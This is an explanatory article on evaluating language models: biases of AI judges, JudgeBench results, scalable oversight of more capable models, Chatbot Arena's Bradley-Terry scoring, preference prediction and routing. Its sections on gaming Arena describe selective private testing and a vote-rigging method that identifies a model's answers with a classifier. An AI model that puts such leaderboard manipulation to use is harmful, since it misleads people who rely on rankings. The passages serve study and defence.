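| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

Since the models are the same, the difference must lie in how the two studies measured the bias. Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers. A longer one may win because it is more complete or lose because it rambles, and these effects can cancel out. Soumik's test is a better measure of verbosity bias because it isolates padding, though it is small and a single model wrote all the longer versions. Model strength does not explain the pattern either, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was more biased than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Huyen's guess holds for only some models.

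Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's study. Given the same content with and without formatting such as headings and bullet points, four of the five judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time. Two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average.

AI judges can fail in a more basic way when a question includes an image. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) replaced the image with a black one, which should have made the answer impossible to verify. On average, Gemini 3 Pro lowered the answer's score by 91% of the maximum possible amount, but GPT-5.1 lowered it by only 19%.

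### Can a weaker model judge a stronger one?

It seems natural for a judge to be stronger than the model it judges. A company could use a cheap model to answer every customer and the best commercial model to check 1% of the answers. But there is no stronger model to judge the strongest one. That model can check its own work and may catch errors such as 10 + 3 = 30, but self-bias makes this a weak test.

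Huyen therefore asks whether a weaker model could act as the judge. The argument in favour is that judging is easier than producing, since many people who cannot write a song can tell whether one is good.

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on questions with objectively correct answers. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and built 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong. As the judge, GPT-4o scored 56.6% with the better of two prompts.

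The researchers also asked the models to solve the questions themselves. GPT-4o solved 54.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. Judging was easier than solving in maths but harder in coding, where GPT-4o solved 74% of the problems and judged 60% of the pairs correctly. A judge only has to choose between two answers, so the models should have scored much higher as judges if judging were easier than solving. Huyen's comparison with songs works for matters of taste, but finding an error in a program can require the same knowledge as writing the program.

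By 2026, scores on the same benchmark were far higher. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its built-in reasoning switched off, chose the correct answer 96.4% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 95.6% of the time. Their test was more lenient because it used only one order per pair, but GPT-4o scored only 66.7% on it.

GPT-4o wrote the answers behind these results, and the best judges of 2026 are much stronger than GPT-4o, so the results do not show that a weak model can judge a strong one. Judging answers at a model's own level is harder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8% when Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from its own answers.

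A judge that scores well on one benchmark may not score well on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with people's preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, which measures correctness. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on both kinds of question before using it.

### Small specialised judges

Huyen sees promise in small models trained to make one kind of judgment. Her book describes three types, according to *Notes on 'AI Engineering' (Chip Huyen) chapter 3* (2025). A reward model scores an answer to a prompt, a reference-based judge compares an answer with a reference, and a preference model predicts which of two answers users will prefer.

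JudgeBench provides some support for small specialised judges. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3%, close to the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the original Llama model scored 40.9%. Part of the gain may come from consistency, because a reward model scores each answer separately and so isn't affected by their order. On coding, the reward model scored exactly 50%, no better than chance. Most of the other specialised judges scored below 50% overall, so training a small model as a judge doesn't guarantee that it will judge well.

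Whether a weaker judge can evaluate a stronger model also matters for scalable oversight, research on how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Huyen argues that if judging is easier than producing, people can evaluate models that outperform them. She cites a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues in which people tested a capable model's consistency, compared several of its answers and then used their own judgment. The JudgeBench results are a reason for caution, because the models' ability to judge an answer stayed close to their ability to produce one.

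### Daily review by people

Huyen's remedy is to keep people involved. The best products she has seen come from teams that have experts review 30 to 1,000 of the application's outputs every day. If the experts' scores fall while the judge's scores rise, the team should investigate the judge. Reviewers also learn how people use the application and can notice changes in their behaviour that an automatic check might miss. She says that even 15 minutes of looking at data has usually given her an insight that saved hours of work.

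If experts and the judge agree on 85% of outputs, a daily sample of 30 has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so a low agreement rate on one day may be due to chance. Combining seven days of samples reduces the margin to about 5 points, and a sample of 1,000 reduces it to about 2. A team that reviews 30 outputs a day should therefore look at trends over weeks.

When an expert and an AI judge disagree, either may be wrong. In the MT-Bench study, researchers showed people GPT-4's reasoning when they disagreed with it. People considered the reasoning reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. They may have been correcting mistakes in some cases and deferring to a persuasive explanation in others. Reviewers should record their own scores before they see the judge's, so that the daily review remains an independent check.

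## Ranking models by comparison, and predicting which one a person will prefer

People who struggle to mark an essay out of ten can often say which of two essays is better. Comparative evaluation relies on this ability. Two or more models answer the same prompt, a person or an AI judge picks the best answer, and an algorithm turns many of these choices into a ranking. Pointwise evaluation instead scores each output or model separately.

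Huyen says Anthropic was the first to rank AI models by comparison, in 2021. In comparative evaluation, the same user sees the candidates' outputs side by side, as when ChatGPT shows two answers and asks which is better. She distinguishes this from A/B testing, in which each user sees only one candidate's output at a time.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users write their own prompts, get answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one or declare a tie. They then learn the models' names. A simple average of wins would overrate models that faced weak opponents. Arena first used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts scores after every match. It later switched to the Bradley-Terry model for better statistical estimation, according to *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025).

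The Bradley-Terry model considers all the votes together and finds the scores that make the recorded results most likely. On Arena's scale, if *s_a* and *s_b* are the scores of models *a* and *b*,

P(*a* beats *b*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*s_b* − *s_a*)/400)).

In Arena's data from July 2023, GPT-4 scored 1189 and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 1104. The 85-point difference gives an exponent of −85/400, or about −0.21, and 10 to that power is about 0.61. GPT-4's chance of winning is therefore 1/(1 + 0.61), or about 62%. Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model, so the 62% includes half of any ties.

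### What a ranking can show

Huyen argues that comparison may become the only option once models exceed human ability. She cites the Llama 2 paper, which reported that people could still give useful feedback when comparing two pieces of writing that were better than the best annotators could produce. Comparison also measures human preference directly, and it has no maximum score, so she expects it not to saturate as long as stronger models keep arriving.

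Voters may be unable to tell the best models apart even though the scores have no maximum. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports Arena's standings of 23 November, in which the first model had 1527 points and the tenth had 1501. The formula gives the first model only about a 54% chance of beating the tenth.

As with AI judges, comparing every pair of models soon becomes impractical as more are added. Arena doesn't need to test every pair thoroughly, because it uses the Bradley-Terry model to infer that if A beats B and B beats C, A will probably beat C. This saves votes, but the inference can fail if A has a particular weakness against C.

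A ranking is also hard to convert into an absolute measure, a limit that *Notes on 'AI Engineering' (Chip Huyen) chapter 3* lists. Adding 100 points to every score in the formula would change none of the predictions, so a score has meaning only relative to the other scores. A support chatbot that beats its predecessor 62% of the time might still resolve too few requests to be worth launching.

Some questions need a correct answer rather than a popular one, such as Huyen's example of whether cell phone radiation is linked to brain tumours. If one model answers "yes" and another "no", votes show what people believe, and a model trained on those votes could learn to repeat a mistake. Users who ask a maths question usually can't choose between two answers, because if they knew the right one they wouldn't have asked. Huyen's argument for using comparison to evaluate models that exceed human ability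 is therefore stronger for writing than for facts that users can't check.

### How hard Arena is to game

Huyen considers comparative evaluation relatively hard to game because it has no reference answers to train a model on. But developers can raise a score in other ways, such as testing many versions and publishing the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 models on Arena shortly before releasing Llama 4. Every score depends partly on luck, so the highest of several scores will be too high on average. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069. Four other models ranked between them.

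Arena correctly replied that the two scores' margins of error overlap, but a developer who can choose which score to publish benefits from this kind of chance difference. The size of that benefit matters more, and it is disputed. Singh and colleagues describe their simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objects that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how widely scores vary, and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

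A rough calculation supports Arena's figure for variants of equal quality. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 50 such scores would be about 14 points too high on average, or somewhat less if many votes were ties.

Even 11 points would have lifted the tenth model to fourth place in the November 2026 standings. The advantage fades as new votes arrive, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires a preliminary label on the score of any model tested before release until the model has enough fresh votes. Developers can still test several variants privately and withdraw them. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected in 2025 that unpublished scores also hide how well companies are doing at building useful models, a problem the new label does not address.

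Developers can also tailor a model to Arena's voters. In April 2025, Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was an experimental version customised for human preference. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training examples from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks.

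Arena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn to do better on the kinds of prompts Arena's users write, even without reference answers. Both sides have commercial interests. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, while Arena sells evaluations to developers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's annualised revenue from these evaluations had reached $100 million by June 2026.

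Someone could also manipulate the votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes an attacker who trains a simple classifier to recognise a model from the words in its answers, then votes for that model whenever it appears. The classifier was right more than 95% of the time. In a simulation, moving the second-ranked model to first place took 696 votes, and moving the fifth-ranked model there took 3,127. Because Arena chooses the models at random, the attacker would need to submit about 45,000 prompts in the first case and 206,000 in the second.

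The researchers worked with Arena's developers, who were adding logins and other defences to their existing bot protection. In January 2025, Arena knew of no real attempt to manipulate its rankings.

A handful of votes can decide first place even without manipulation. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) removed two of 57,477 votes, and the top two models, both versions of GPT-4, changed places. In both votes, one of the GPT-4 versions had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

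This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the two versions were almost tied and the researchers searched for the most influential votes. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that random changes barely affected the overall ranking. In a stricter test, a lower-ranked model had to overtake a higher-ranked one by more than the margin of error, which took about 13 times as many changes on average. A small lead on Arena is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, but a large lead is much harder to overturn.

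### Predicting the winner for each prompt

An overall ranking favours the same model for every prompt, but people sometimes prefer a weaker model's answer. In February 2024, Huyen tested whether a program could predict these cases. Her preference predictor takes a prompt and the names of two models, and estimates which model's answer a person will prefer. It doesn't use the answers, so it can predict the preference before either model runs.

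She used 33,000 Arena votes on 20 models from July 2023. DistilBERT, a small language model, converted each prompt into numbers. Other neural networks represented the two models and estimated which would win. She trained the system on 90% of the data, leaving out ties because it performed better without them. This left 20,927 votes, or about 110 for each of the 190 pairs of models. She randomly swapped the order of the two models in half the matches.

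The other 10% of the data contained 2,367 matches without ties. As a baseline, Huyen always picked the model with the higher Arena score.

| Test matches | Arena scores | Predictor without prompts | Predictor with prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,367 without ties | 74.1% | 75.0% | 76.2% |
| 355 of these involving GPT-4 | 85.1% | 86.2% | 87.0% |

Huyen describes the improvement as 2.1%, the difference between the first and last columns. But 0.9 points of that came from a version given only the models' names. Adding the prompt contributed the other 1.2 points, or about 28 more correct predictions. For matches involving GPT-4, it added three correct predictions.

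A single accuracy figure on 2,367 matches has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the prompt's effect could easily be due to chance. Both versions were tested on the same matches, which makes the comparison more precise if they usually agreed. The 28-match gain is significant at the usual 95% level only if exactly one version was right in at most about 200 matches, or 9% of the total. Huyen does not report how often this happened.

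She also had no separate validation set, which developers normally use to choose a model's settings. If she chose settings by their results on the test matches, the reported accuracy is probably too high. She acknowledges the omission and calls the experiment a proof of concept.

The data may also have hidden a larger effect. Huyen notes that 180 of the prompts were "hello" or "hi", which do little to separate strong models from weak ones. Friends who had run such comparisons in their own products told her that most users vote at random without reading both answers. If many Arena users do the same, no predictor could come close to 100% accuracy. The experiment shows that prediction is possible with little data, but not that the prompt helps.

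Huyen then used the predictor to make a leaderboard for a single prompt. She ran it on all 190 pairs of models and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to its predictions. For "Derive the elastic wave equation", GPT-4 scored 1214 and the weakest of the nine models shown scored 915. The scores for "hello, how are you?" were much closer together than those for a difficult physics question. In general, the predictor rated weak models nearly as highly as strong ones on easy prompts, but lower on hard ones. Its confidence in GPT-4 was highest on coding prompts and prompts in Russian. For one Russian prompt, it gave GPT-4 an average win rate of 91.55% against the other models.

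These patterns are plausible, but Huyen did not check the individual leaderboards against people's choices. That would require many votes on the same prompt, and an Arena vote is usually on a prompt that one user has just written.

### From a prediction to a routing rule

Model routing sends each prompt to the model that should serve it best for its cost and speed. If a cheap model will probably answer as well as an expensive one, a company can save money by using the cheap one. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, express this as a rule with a threshold, α:

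- if P(strong model wins) ≥ α, use the strong model;
- otherwise, use the weak model.

The budget determines α. Suppose a company can afford the strong model for half of its prompts. It can run the predictor on 1,000 past prompts and set α at the median predicted probability. If the median is 0.70, a new prompt with a probability of 0.85 goes to the strong model and one with 0.55 goes to the weak model.

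Huyen's accuracy figures don't measure how useful a predictor would be for routing prompts to models. A predictor that picked GPT-4 to win every match would be right 85.1% of the time in her test. It would be useless for routing if it gave GPT-4 the same probability of winning on every prompt, but valuable if it gave GPT-4 a lower probability on prompts that a weaker model could handle.

Ong and colleagues tested routing with GPT-4 as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B, which cost about a hundredth as much per word, as the weak one. They trained several routers on Arena votes and other data, then measured how many prompts each had to send to GPT-4 to close half the quality gap between the two models.

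| Benchmark | Score relative to GPT-4 | Sent to GPT-4 by the best router | Sent to GPT-4 by random routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 95% | 13.4% | 49.0% |
| MMLU | 92% | 35.4% | 50.1% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 87% | 33.6% | 50.0% |

The researchers report that their best router cost 3.66 times less than random routing on MT-Bench. At their prices, the saving over using GPT-4 for everything would be about seven times. Retaining 95% of GPT-4's score is less impressive than it sounds, because 95% is halfway between the two models' scores. Mixtral alone must therefore have reached about 89% of GPT-4's score, at a hundredth of the price.

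The training data made a large difference. When trained on Arena votes alone, every router performed close to random on MMLU and GSM8K, whose questions differ from typical Arena prompts. On MT-Bench, a router built on BERT, a larger relative of the DistilBERT model that Huyen used, did worse than random and had to send 78% of prompts to GPT-4. Adding about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, for around $700, cut that share to just under 20%. Arena's team had already told Huyen that GPT-4's comparisons worked better for this purpose than noisy public votes.

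One of the four routers requires no training, yet it sometimes beat the more elaborate ones. For each new prompt, it fits a Bradley-Terry model to past votes, giving more weight to votes on similar prompts, much like a nearest-neighbour method. With Arena votes alone, it had the best average result on MT-Bench across different budgets. A trained router overtook it once the researchers added GPT-4's judgments, but the simple router was again slightly ahead when they switched to two new pairs of models, from the Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 families, without retraining. Its main drawback was speed, as it handled about 3 requests per second, compared with 155 for the fastest trained router.

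### Routers built on Arena votes

Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a method from Arena's researchers, develops Huyen's idea of a leaderboard for each prompt. Her predictor compares two models at a time, so ranking 20 models takes 190 predictions. Prompt-to-Leaderboard trains a language model to read a prompt and produce Bradley-Terry scores for all the models at once. A router can then pick the model with the highest score, or the best one within a budget. A router of this kind reached first place on Arena in January 2025.

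Arena launched a routing product called Max in February 2026, according to TestingCatalog's *ICYMI* (2026), and extended it beyond text in May. According to Arena's *Introducing Max*, the router draws on more than five million votes, and an early version ranked first on the leaderboard with a score of 1500. A version that also considered speed scored 1495 and began its answers more than 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model. By the Bradley-Terry formula, voters would prefer the slower version only 50.7% of the time, so the faster one was almost as good.

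Max's first place shows that it can predict what Arena's voters like, since Arena users supplied both the votes used to build the router and the votes that ranked it. Max only roughly matched the best individual models on fixed benchmarks, which Arena did not specifically optimise it for. A company whose users ask different questions would need to test the router on its own prompts. Ong and colleagues found that a small amount of suitable data can help. Adding about 1,500 MMLU questions, less than 2% of the training data, reduced the share of prompts that the best router sent to GPT-4 on that benchmark from 45% to 35%.
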